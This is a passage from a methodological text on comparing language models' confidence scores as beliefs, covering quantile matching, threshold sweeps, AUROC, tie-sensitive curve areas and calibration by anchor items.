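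Under quantile matching, the same share of each model's propositions count as beliefs, such as the 20% with the highest scores. Adding a constant to a model's scores or multiplying them by a positive constant does not affect the selection, because the propositions stay in the same order. The method suits questions such as whether two families are surest of the same propositions. It fails when scores saturate. If a model gives half of the propositions its highest score, 95, no threshold can separate out a top 20%.

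A threshold sweep repeats the comparison at many values of $t$. This tests whether a conclusion depends on the choice of 0.9, but it doesn't correct for different link functions. If two models have equal beliefs but Model X's scores are shifted upwards by 1, X passes more propositions at nearly every threshold, so the false difference looks robust. Stretching can also make results look more stable than they are. Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.95 raises the required belief from 0.80 to 0.95 for a model with $b = 1$, but only from 0.61 to 0.73 for one with $b = 3$.

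Varying the two models' thresholds separately is more informative. If X leads when both thresholds are 0.90, the researcher can raise X's to 0.96, which offsets an upward shift of 1 in log-odds. If X still leads, a shift of that size can't explain the result. She can repeat this for stretches of the log-odds and report how different the link functions would have to be to reverse the order.

The AUROC for separating true from false propositions also stays the same under any shift or stretch of a model's scores. But it measures how well those scores track the truth, which depends on how hard the task is for that model. Across the models and tasks in Servajean and Servajean, the AUROC of confidence correlated at 0.9 with $d'$ on the task itself. DeepSeek had a higher AUROC when judging sentiment than Mistral had when telling speech from writing, although Mistral's confidence reflected more of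 the information available to the model.

Other threshold-free statistics are sensitive to ties, including the area under the curve that shows accuracy as a researcher rejects more of the least confident answers. Merdjanovska and colleagues computed this area for five confidence measures in Qwen3 32B. One measure, the share of four sampled answers that agreed, ranked first when straight lines joined the points on the curve and last when the curve moved in steps. Four samples allow only a few distinct scores, so no threshold can produce the results that the straight lines show between those points.

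None of these methods sets every model's threshold at the same degree of belief, but anchor items can if each model reports its beliefs about them the same way it reports its other beliefs. In the earlier example with coloured balls, a researcher counting beliefs of at least 0.9 would set the threshold at 98 for Model X and 90 for Model Y, because those are the numbers the models gave for a known chance of 90%.
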